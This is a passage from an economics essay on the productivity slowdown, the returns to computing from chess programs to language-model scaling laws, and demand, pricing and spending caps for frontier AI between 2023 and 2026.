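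A delay between investment and productivity gains is also a less convincing explanation for this slowdown than for the earlier one. Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that the productivity gains from a firm's computers peaked about seven years after it bought them. If smartphones and cloud services had followed the same schedule, purchases made from 2007 to 2010 would have produced their largest gains between 2014 and 2017, when growth was weak.

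Productivity growth in one decade hardly predicts growth in the next, which helps the optimists' case. Using US data since 1948, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that growth one percentage point faster in one decade went with growth less than 0.1 points faster in the next, and that the earlier rate explained under 1 percent of the variation in the later one. A forecaster in 2015 therefore had little reason to expect slow growth just because growth had been slow, though the result gave no reason to expect a boom either.

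In *Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?*, Syverson (2018) also listed the possibility that a few firms were getting most of the benefits of new technology and using up much of the gain in fights to win or protect those benefits. This resembles Gordon's older point about firms taking one another's customers.

### Free services and mismeasurement

Growth may only have appeared to slow, because national accounts mostly count what people pay for. Nobody pays to search the web or use Facebook. When a free phone map replaces a paper map that someone used to buy, measured output can fall even though people get something better.

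People value these services highly. In online experiments by Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), the median user wanted about $48 to give up Facebook for a month. Survey answers implied that the median person would need about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year.

The slowdown is also very large, however. If productivity had kept growing 1.5 percentage points faster for 11 years, output per hour in 2015 would have been about 18 percent higher. Syverson's *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017) put the missing output at $3 trillion a year or more, over $9,000 for every American. He tested the explanation in four ways:

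- **Other countries:** If uncounted digital benefits were the cause, the slowdown should have been larger in countries that used or produced more information technology. Its size was unrelated to either.
- **Value to consumers:** Existing estimates of the benefits of internet technologies came to far less than $3 trillion.
- **Technology industries:** To account for even a modest part of the missing output, the industries that make and service information technology would have had to grow several times as fast as the statistics showed.
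- **Wages:** When a company pays staff to make a free product, their wages count as income although there is no sale to count as output. National income did exceed measured output after 2004. But the gap had opened before the slowdown, and it came from unusually high profits, not wages.

The later estimate for search engines seems to weaken the second test. At $17,500 for each American adult, search alone would be worth more than the missing $3 trillion. But people already had search engines in 2004, and output has always left out most of what consumers gain. Gordon's audiences recognized, for example, that few people would give up running water for the amount they pay for it. Mismeasurement can explain the slowdown only if the uncounted benefits grew much faster after 2004 than before.

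In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) found no sign that mismeasurement of computer hardware explained the slowdown in labor productivity. Statisticians had also understated improvements in hardware before 2004, when the United States produced more of it. Correcting the error therefore raised growth more in the earlier period and made the slowdown slightly worse. They agreed that smartphones and free services had made people better off, but mostly by helping them get more from their own time, a benefit that business output doesn't include. They also found that these gains were too small to make up for the loss from slower productivity growth.

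Together, these tests make it very unlikely that the slowdown was an illusion. Syverson's comparison of countries also weakens Gordon's explanation. If fading gains from computing were the main cause everywhere, the countries that relied on it most should have slowed the most, as they should have under mismeasurement, but they did not. Fernald's industry data still support Gordon's explanation for the United States, but something else must have slowed growth across the rich world.

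### Software and the revival since 2017

US labor productivity growth rose to 2.0 percent a year between 2017 and 2024. In the published version of their paper (2026), Bontadini and colleagues attribute half of this growth, and half of the increase over the 2012–17 rate, to software, including research to develop it. The table breaks down software's contribution in percentage points a year, using figures from their *Supplemental Appendix* (2026).

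| | 2012–17 | 2017–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity in software industries | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Software capital used by software industries | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Software capital used by other industries | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Total from software | 0.42 | 1.02 |

More than half of the contribution in 2017–24 came from the software industries, which produced only about 6 percent of business output. Gordon had made a similar observation about computer manufacturing in the 1990s. Cloud computing may make the contribution look more concentrated than it is. Bontadini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Software Eating the World?* that when a retailer rents software and servers, national accounts often treat the rent as a running cost, even though the retailer uses this capital much as if it had bought it.

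Bontadini and colleagues think AI is already visible in these figures, but they measured all software. In 2022 American companies spent about eight times as much of their own money on software research as on AI research, and most of the period came before ChatGPT's release. It is also uncertain whether the revival began in 2017. In Syverson's view, slow growth continued until the pandemic and was followed by a large swing that was probably mostly a statistical distortion. He sees growth of about 2.2 percent a year only since mid-2022, and thinks this timing is evidence against AI alone having started the revival.

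Growth averaged about 1.5 percent a year from 2012 to 2024, very close to the 1.55 percent Gordon had projected and below the 1.8 percent Byrne and colleagues had expected.

Gordon's earlier forecast that information technology would take a declining share of the economy's spending was less accurate. Between 2012–17 and 2017–24, the share of business income that went to software capital rose from 4.9 to 6.9 percent, and annual growth in software capital per hour worked rose from 5.9 to 9.8 percent. After half a century of buying software, businesses were still buying more, though these figures do not show whether the spending paid off.

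## How much capability more computing buys, from chess programs to frontier AI

Gordon doubted that people would find enough uses for faster chips. A narrower question is how much better a computer gets at a single job when it has more computing power. This effect is easiest to study in jobs with a clear score, such as chess.

### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected decades of records on five jobs: playing chess, playing Go, forecasting temperatures, predicting how proteins fold, and deciding where to drill for oil. Many earlier studies of the returns to computers had counted dollars. Thompson and colleagues measured computing power itself, and fitted a line of this form to each job:

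performance = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(computing power)

Here *b* is the gain from ten times as much computing.

| Job | Gain from ten times the computing | Share of variation that computing explains |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points (the usual rating scale) | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature three days ahead | 0.33°F smaller error | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
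| BP's exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points more successes | 85% |

Steady gains therefore took exponentially more computing. A chess program gains 242 points when its computing rises from 1 unit to 10, an increase of 9 units. The next 242 points take 90 more units, and the 242 after that take 900 more.

Each extra move that a chess program looks ahead multiplies the number of positions it must consider. If each player has ten possible moves on each turn, a program that looks four moves ahead must consider 10,000 positions, and one that looks six moves ahead must consider a million. Weather models divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the blocks' length, width and height takes eight times as much calculation.

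How bad these returns look depends partly on how strength is measured. A player rated 242 points above an opponent can expect to score about four times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 484 points above can expect about sixteen times as much. By that ratio, a hundred times the computing makes a program about sixteen times as strong, so the returns still diminish, but much less severely than they appear to in rating points.

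Some of these estimates are more reliable than others. The one for proteins is based on only five data points, because hardly any of about 200 papers reported how much computing they had used. For oil, Thompson and colleagues planned to study four companies but got usable data for only one, BP. They estimated that if BP's computing had stayed the same, its success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year as the easy sites ran out. That is hard to believe, because at that pace a success rate of 70 percent would fall to zero in five years.

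The effect of more computing is also hard to separate from that of better algorithms, because both improved over the same decades. A modern chess program on an ordinary PC from 1994 would have played about as well as Garry Kasparov, the world champion whom IBM's Deep Blue supercomputer beat a few years later. Algorithms must therefore have contributed much more than the 12 percent of variation that computing leaves unexplained in chess. Thompson and colleagues accept that their figures for computing include the changes in algorithms needed to use it.

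Their best evidence that computing itself helps comes from experiments. For example, the US weather agency NOAA can take a forecast that normally has to finish in one hour and let it run for two, to see whether a faster computer would be worth buying. They also argue that owners would not have spent so much on machines that didn't work. This is weaker evidence because, as Attewell noted, buyers can be wrong.

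### Scaling laws for language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Developers measure a model's errors by its loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model with a loss of 6 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 400 equally likely tokens, and at a loss of 3 that number falls to about 20.

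A scaling law is a fitted formula that links the loss to a model's size, its data or its compute, meaning the amount of calculation that goes into training it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They found that

loss = (constant ÷ compute)^0.05

so multiplying compute by *k* multiplies the loss by *k*^−0.05.

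| Compute | Loss, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 89% |
| 100 times as much | 79% |
| 1,000 times as much | 71% |
| 1,000,000 times as much | 50% |

Ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. The trend was smooth, but Kaplan and colleagues noted that it would have to flatten before the loss reached zero.

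Later researchers changed this picture in two ways. First, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Their model, Chinchilla, used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter as many parameters and was trained on four times as much data. It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

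Second, they added a floor to the formula, because nobody can predict every word of a text, however good the model. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found mistakes in the original fit and re-estimated it as

loss = 1.82 + 482 ÷ parameters^0.348 + 2,085 ÷ tokens^0.366

Only the last two terms can shrink. If a developer divides compute well between a larger model and more data, their sum falls in proportion to compute^−0.18. Ten times the compute cuts it by 34 percent, and halving it takes about 50 times the compute rather than a million times.

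Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives it a loss of 1.97, only 0.16 above the floor. Ten times the compute would lower the loss to 1.92. That reduction is a third of the possible improvement but less than 3 percent of the total loss, so it can look much better or much worse than the 2020 formula implied, depending on the measure. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes the difference between the two studies mainly to the earlier study's small models, incomplete parameter count, and choice of formula.

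Under the later formula, if the data stayed fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would remove only about half of Chinchilla's remaining 0.16. This limit could matter soon. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the public internet holds about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, and that developers already train on nearly that much. Developers can also use models to generate new training data, which works best in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers.

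### Ord's criticism and a reply

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) that scaling laws are evidence of predictable but very poor returns. He defined accuracy as one divided by the loss. By the 2020 formula, the required compute then grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable if the power is much above 3. GPT-3 was visibly better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 than GPT-3, but each used about 70 times as much compute as the one before. Ord thought that people in any other field would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources.

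In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group, he said that developers had halved the error once by using a million times as much compute. He thought they could perhaps halve it again, but "probably" not a third time.

Ord's arithmetic is right, but customers don't pay for accuracy as he measures it, which is one divided by the loss. By that measure, narrowing a model's choice from 400 tokens to 20 only doubles its accuracy. He acknowledged that a model's practical value might rise much faster than its technical scores, and that a company could then profit even as its costs soared.

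Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, explain how this could happen. Suppose a task has many steps, the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task. The longest task it can finish half the time has

number of steps = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(*p*)

| Accuracy on each step | Steps it can complete half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
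| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 percent would barely change its score on a test of single steps, but it lets the model do tasks ten times as long. If an employer pays for a finished job, that small gain could be worth a great deal.

This is a good reason not to judge models by short tests, but it doesn't fully answer Ord. In the formula, doubling the length of a task requires roughly halving the error rate. If the error rate fell only as slowly as the loss did in the 2020 formula, that would take a million times the compute, or about 50 times at the rate implied by the later fit. The reply therefore depends on how quickly extra compute reduces errors in practice.

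Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right. Larger models stayed accurate for many more steps, and the benefit of size did not seem to diminish, though the researchers tested at most four sizes from any one model family.

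The experiment also showed that the formula is too simple, because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Making the models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason before answering did.

Better technical scores don't always bring commercial value. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 improved about as much as scaling laws predicted, according to Bengio and colleagues, but the company discontinued it.

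### Compute spent on answering

Developers can also use compute after training, by letting a model work through a problem at length before it answers. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it published charts showing that the model's scores on a difficult high school mathematics exam rose steadily with the compute used in training and answering. Ord pointed out that the compute axis was logarithmic, so each equal gain took several times as much compute as the last, as in chess.

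But a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user, while someone has to pay for extra reasoning each time a model does it. Users can limit that cost by saving the extra reasoning for problems where it is worth the money.

Suppose a model has a 40 percent chance of solving a problem with $1 of compute, 50 percent with $10 and 60 percent with $100. Going from $1 to $10 costs $9 for ten more percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if a solution is worth more than $90. Going from $10 to $100 costs $90 for the same gain, so a solution must be worth more than $900. Few everyday questions are worth that much to answer, but fixing a bug in a bank's software might be.

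*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) argues that reasoning models have no natural saturation point, because more compute can always give them longer chains of thought or more chances to correct themselves. The paper is probably right that these models can use far more compute than earlier software could, but users won't necessarily pay for it. In the example above, most users would stop at $1 or $10 even though $100 gives a better answer.

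Reasoning also helps with some problems more than others. Bengio and colleagues noted in early 2026 that most of the evidence that it helps came from mathematics and programming, and that experts disagreed about whether the gains would carry over to other fields.

### Better algorithms

Developers also keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. Bengio and colleagues report an estimate that the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year, but the data are also consistent with anything from a half to a sixth. After four years, the same result would need between a 16th and about a 1,300th of the original compute.

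According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, an older forecast based on scaling trends implied that a billion-dollar version of one model would reach a pass rate of only about 80 percent on a test, and a trillion-dollar version 90 percent. Record scores had already passed both levels because people had found better ways to use existing models.

Ord replied that better algorithms don't change the basic relationship between compute and quality. If each improvement in quality takes ten times the compute, it will still take ten times the compute after a year of progress, but from a lower starting point. This is true if an algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but some algorithms may save more on larger models.

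*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) tested a new method of adjusting a model's parameters during training. The standard method needed up to 1.4 times as much compute to match it, and the new method's advantage grew with model size. Some rival methods lost part of their advantage as models grew. The largest model tested had only 2.6 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how the methods would compare at the scale of frontier AI, the most capable general models.

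### Capability in late 2026

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It estimates how long a human expert would need for the longest software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. This time horizon, as METR calls it, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025 and faster after that.

In January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks.

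METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

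Checks of METR's method suggest that the trend is real but the exact figures are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error could make any model's time horizon too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth was easier than it looked, but this doesn't explain the growth since.

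METR plots time horizons against release dates, so its chart does not directly show the return on compute. But the growth in time horizons can be roughly compared with the growth in training compute, which Bengio and colleagues put at a factor of about five a year. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, more slowly than compute. If it doubles every four months, as Newsroom America reports for METR's original chart, it grows by a factor of eight a year, faster than compute.

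At the faster rate, task length grows faster than training compute, but this apparent increase in returns is partly due to better algorithms. If they make each unit of compute three times as effective every year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, which outpaces task length even at the faster rate. The comparison is only approximate because the figures cover different periods.

Progress has also been faster than most people expected. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd estimated what models could do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he writes that he had underestimated progress, as had superforecasters, the public and AI experts. He had also predicted that initial training and extra compute for answering would both keep improving models through 2028, and so far they have. Like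 METR's chart, his comparison measures progress over time, and developers used far more compute over that period.

AI models that do well on hard problems can still be unreliable on easy ones. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading models could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count the objects in an image, reason about physical space or recover from basic errors in long tasks.

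Ord has suggested that an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps with little help) has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task, according to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026). If this held, an agent with a 12-hour time horizon could do four-hour tasks about 80 percent of the time, but it would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes. The ten-minute figure may matter more to users who can't easily check the work.

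### How growing budgets hide diminishing returns

Progress can stay rapid despite diminishing returns as long as compute keeps growing quickly. Suppose a model's score rises by 10 points whenever compute grows tenfold. If compute grows fivefold every year, the score rises by about 7 points every year. A chart of scores by date is a straight line, even though each year's gain takes five times as much extra compute as the previous year's.

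Each tenfold increase in computing power adds an estimated 242 Elo points to a chess program's rating. Computing power grew by 38 percent a year, which by that estimate would add 34 points annually, close to the actual gain of about 38 points.

The pattern depends on continued funding. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a single frontier training run at about $500 million in early 2026 and expected the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. They warn that companies may cut spending sharply if revenue disappoints, and progress would then depend more on better algorithms.

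If budgets stayed flat, progress would probably slow but not stop. Suppose a dollar buys 40 percent more compute each year and better algorithms still make the same compute go three times as far. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 4.2 a year instead of 15. In the example above, the yearly gain falls from 11.8 points to 6.2, or about half. It falls to 45 percent of its old rate with the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress and 63 percent with the highest. The slowdown could be worse, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, or milder, if AI speeds up their work.

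The *International AI Safety Report* includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The OECD considered all four plausible. In the first, AI progress stalls after 2025, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960. In the second, it slows, as the discovery of antibiotics did once scientists had found the easy ones. In the other two, it continues or accelerates. The measurements from 2026 are strong evidence against a stall so far, but spending was growing at the time, so they are much weaker evidence about what would happen if it leveled off.

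The cost of the computers that ran the best chess programs peaked around the time Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then fell as people began to prefer cheaper machines. The programs kept improving because chips got cheaper and algorithms got better. By 2021 the best program was rated 665 points above the highest rating any human had ever reached.

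## Uses of and demand for frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

A model can keep getting better at a task after most people have all the help they want with it. This may already be true of translation. In late 2025, software developers who bought AI for translation mostly chose cheap, fairly weak models, although much better ones were available. Judging whether demand for AI's obvious uses is becoming saturated therefore requires evidence about what people use AI for and how they respond when it gets cheaper.

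### The first popular uses

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by July 2025 about 10 percent of the world's adults had adopted it. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used software to classify a representative sample of conversations from personal accounts. Nearly 80 percent of the conversations involved practical guidance, looking for information, or writing. Writing was the most common use at work, and programming made up a small share of all conversations.

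Programming was much more prominent elsewhere. In February 2026, tasks from computing and mathematical jobs made up 35 percent of conversations on Claude.ai, the chatbot website of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, according to the company's Economic Index report *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026). Programming also accounted for nearly half the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models. Customer support appears mainly in Anthropic's API, which lets a company's own software send requests to a model. Companies use the API to answer questions about payments and bills automatically.

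Programming may have been an early use of AI for some of the same reasons that payroll was an early use of computers in the 1950s. Payroll had exact rules, and companies could measure the savings. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) describes software as a field where AI's output is economically important and comparatively easy to check. A programmer can test code by running it, which isn't possible with work such as a strategy memo.

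Anthropic cites a survey in which 40 percent of US employees said they used AI at work, up from 20 percent in 2023. That is fast adoption for a new technology, but the figures don't measure how much employees used AI or what they used it for.

### How the mix changed

Writing fell from 34 percent of ChatGPT requests in July 2024 to 21 percent in data that OpenAI published in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Practical advice had become the largest category, at 28.1 percent, and programming help had fallen to 4.6 percent.

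Writing's share of ChatGPT use fell by more than a third, but total use was growing quickly, so the fall does not show that demand for writing was saturated. ChatGPT had about 200 million weekly users in August 2024 and 1.2 billion in November 2026. If the average user sent as many messages as before, people were sending nearly four times as many writing requests, and other uses had grown even faster.

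The work-related share of ChatGPT requests fell from 51.6 to 32.2 percent, according to *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026). Most of that decline was probably over by mid-2025, when Chatterji and colleagues already put use outside work at more than 70 percent. The figures leave out business accounts, so an employee whose company buys her a subscription is no longer counted, even if she uses ChatGPT more than before.

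Anthropic's data offer better evidence of diminishing returns. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai fell from 24 to 19 percent of conversations, and personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent. The average value of a task, which Anthropic estimates from the hourly wage of the people who normally do it, fell from $49.30 to $47.90, partly because more people were asking simple questions about sports results, the weather and the like. Anthropic sees this as a normal adoption curve, in which early users concentrate on valuable work and later users bring a wider range of tasks.

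A 3 percent drop is small, though, and some of it came from programmers moving to the API, where their valuable work continued outside the sample. Nearly all the tasks had also appeared in Anthropic's earlier samples, so people were spreading out over known uses more than finding new ones.

In the API, however, the shares of two kinds of automated work at least doubled in those three months: finding and contacting potential customers, and monitoring financial markets. After OpenAI released a new image model in April 2026, making and analyzing media became the fastest-growing use of ChatGPT and reached 7.8 percent of messages, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). The new capability seems to have shifted demand, as the spreadsheet did for personal computers.

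### The move to agents

The largest change in 2026 was the spread of agents. Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work, had more than five times as many weekly users on June 1 as on January 1. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work for OpenAI, compared the use of Codex and ChatGPT in the four weeks to mid-June.

| Group | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex's share of the tokens the models wrote |
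|---|---|---|
| People with personal accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| People with business accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | nearly all | 99.8% |

These figures imply that a Codex user with a personal account generated at least 20 times as many tokens as someone who used only ChatGPT. Demand for AI can therefore grow greatly without new customers, if existing ones start delegating work to AI instead of just chatting with it.

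People also gave Codex longer tasks. The share of individual users who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in about five months. From August 2025, the number of users who were not developers grew 137-fold among individuals and 189-fold in organizations, according to OpenAI. That number started very low because Codex began as a tool for programmers.

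Anthropic (2026) found in its June Economic Index report that the median chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produced one in Claude Code, its agent for programmers, took a single human prompt. Gordon identified the user's time as the limit on computing, and a user who delegates to an agent spends much less time per token.

OpenAI's own employees increased their use the most. The median researcher there generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role 13 times as many. But OpenAI neither limits its employees' use nor charges them for it, and people can use far more AI when it is free to them than they would pay for.

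### Falling prices and rising spending

The test for earlier computers was whether total spending rose as prices fell. Applying it to AI requires a price for a fixed level of capability, because token prices are hard to compare over time when the models keep changing.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) matched prices from OpenRouter to the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's combined score on eight tests. The lowest price for a model about as capable as GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, fell to roughly a thousandth of its starting level over two years. Yet the average price buyers paid hardly changed in 2025, staying near $1 per million tokens for text sent to a model and between $2 and $4 for text the model wrote.

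Buyers had moved to better models, and the score of the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during the year. A later version of the study, quoted in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, compares this shift with the history of personal computers and smartphones.

Most AI buyers pay for models better than GPT-4, when they could still get something close to it for almost nothing. This suggests that they value the improvement, though they may be overestimating it. Gordon didn't have that choice with computers, because he couldn't have bought a $36 computer as good as his old one.

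Spending rose as well. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that businesses' spending on API access grew from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. If demand had not shifted, the elasticity would be

size of elasticity = 1 + ln(growth in spending) ÷ ln(fall in price)

Spending grew 2.4-fold in six months. A thousandfold fall in price over two years is equivalent to a 5.6-fold fall every six months, which gives a price elasticity of demand of about 1.5. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, estimates a slower fall for GPT-4's level of capability, around 90 percent in 16 months, which would give an elasticity of about 2.0.

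So AI passes the old test, at least for the first half of 2025. But the calculation is very rough, because it applies the price of one level of capability to the whole market and attributes all the growth from better models and new products to lower prices. Gordon's figure of 1.96 for computers between 1972 and 1987 had the same problem.

### What day-to-day prices show

Demirer and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of price on demand by studying open models, which developers let others download. Anyone with enough chips can run one, so several companies often sell access to the same model at different prices. The researchers compared how many tokens these companies sold each day, using 32,539 daily observations from 2025. Their three estimates control for progressively more differences between the products. The last two columns show what each estimate would mean if a price halved.

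| What the estimate compares | Elasticity | Tokens bought | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models and hosts on the same day | 0.55 | 1.5 times as many | −27% |
| Hosts of the same model | 1.08 | 2.1 times as many | +6% |
| Changes at one host, relative to others selling the same model that day | 1.11 | 2.2 times as many | +8% |

The first estimate is too low because better models cost more and also attract more buyers, which hides the effect of price. The researchers trust the third estimate most. Its margin of error runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the data fit anything from a fall in spending of about 20 percent to a rise of about 45 percent.

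These elasticities also describe a single host, and the elasticity for the whole market should be lower. Suppose two hosts each sell 100 tokens. One cuts its price by 10 percent and sells 111, while the other's sales fall to 92. The first host's elasticity is 1.1. But across both hosts, the average price has fallen by 5 percent and sales have risen by only 1.5 percent, so the elasticity is 0.3. Demirer and colleagues therefore concluded that, in the short run, cheaper AI probably doesn't raise total spending on it.

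That reading of the daily data is reasonable, but the data have other limits. OpenRouter can choose the host for its customers, partly by price, so its software accounts for some of the response. Its customers are mostly developers and start-ups, and Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that it handles just under 1 percent of the market. It served more than 100 trillion tokens in 2025, while Microsoft's Azure service processed that many in the second quarter alone. The estimates also cover only open models. Nagle and Yue found that closed models, which only their developers and chosen partners can sell, took about 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens despite costing six times as much on average.

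The price elasticity of demand can be low from one day to the next and still be high over several years, because companies need time after a price cut to redesign work such as customer support. Demirer and colleagues make this point and think it fits the huge growth in token use across the industry.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its use grew almost exactly as fast as use of the previous version fell. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was cheap and fast but less capable than the best models, seemed to expand the market instead. A few releases are too little evidence to be sure, but lower prices may bring in new work even if better models mostly take over work that older ones were already doing.

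### Signs of saturation

#### Slower growth in users

*출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and 900 million in February 2026, but did not reach a billion until the end of July. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025. The article attributes the delay to competition from Google and Anthropic. If so, the delay partly reflects people choosing other chatbots rather than giving up chatbots altogether.

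Growth in ChatGPT's weekly users then picked up again. An OpenAI executive put the number at 1.2 billion on November 2, with about 200 million added in the previous 60 days, as reported in 金融界's *OpenAI消费者产品负责人称，ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿、过去60天新增约2亿* (2026). Reading the slow months as the top of an S-curve would have been a mistake, like the one Nolan made about computing budgets. But not all users are paying customers, and the data vendor TickerTrends (2026), in *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI’s ARR Growth*, estimates that OpenAI's annualized revenue grew by only 1.9 percent between October 2 and November 25.

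#### Caps on spending

In early 2026, some large companies encouraged employees to use as many tokens as they could, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. Amazon ranked staff on a leaderboard, and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews. By June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were limiting AI use, and Amazon had dropped its leaderboard, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026).

Agents had tripled companies' AI bills even as the price per token fell, according to 张, in *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流*. The article also reports that Uber spent its whole 2026 budget for AI programming tools by April, then capped each employee at $1,500 a month per tool. Research by the payments company Ramp, cited in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026), put spending by the heaviest users at about $7,500 per employee per month. An Uber executive had said that the productivity gains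 were not clear enough to justify the cost.

This is good evidence of waste. Employees who pay nothing for tokens will use them on jobs worth far less than the tokens cost, especially if a leaderboard ranks their usage. The company then pays $10 for the equivalent of the insurer's $6 newsletter. It is much weaker evidence of saturation, because a cap of $1,500 a month still allows $18,000 a year for each tool, and no company would allow that if it thought the useful work had run out.

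Caps can also block good uses. *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) reported in October that some of the consulting firm's staff had been spending as much as $1,000 a month and were scrambling to keep their access. Accenture denied that it had set a firm limit. *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) described a leaked memo saying that spending above $29 needed approval and had to come out of a project's budget. If the memo was accurate, a consultant could still use more by persuading a manager that the project justified the expense, which is how Nolan thought mature companies should control computing.

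Not every company cut back. In June, the head of engineering at Databricks, a software company, said the company set no limit on its engineers' AI budgets.

#### Cheaper models

Companies also began sending simple tasks to cheaper models, and software firms now sell "routers" that do this automatically. Demirer and colleagues found that the most expensive tenth of models on OpenRouter cost 50 to 150 times as much as the cheapest tenth. Small improvements in capability also cost disproportionately more near the top of the range, so buyers can save a lot by accepting a somewhat weaker model.

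In late 2025, OpenRouter customers chose stronger models for some uses than for others. Programmers chose models with an average score of 0.51 and translators 0.32, when the best model scored above 0.7. Translation customers paid an average of 17 cents per million tokens sent, compared with $1.40 for people trying to improve websites' rankings in search engines. Across all uses, about 90% of the tokens people bought came from models that scored about 0.6 or lower.

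Demand for more capable translation models may be close to saturation, since buyers can get a better model but don't think it is worth the price. The amount of translation could still grow, because a company that switches to a model costing a fiftieth as much can translate 50 times as many documents for the same money. But if it has only twice as many worth translating, its spending on translation will fall by 96 percent.

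### Signs that demand is still growing

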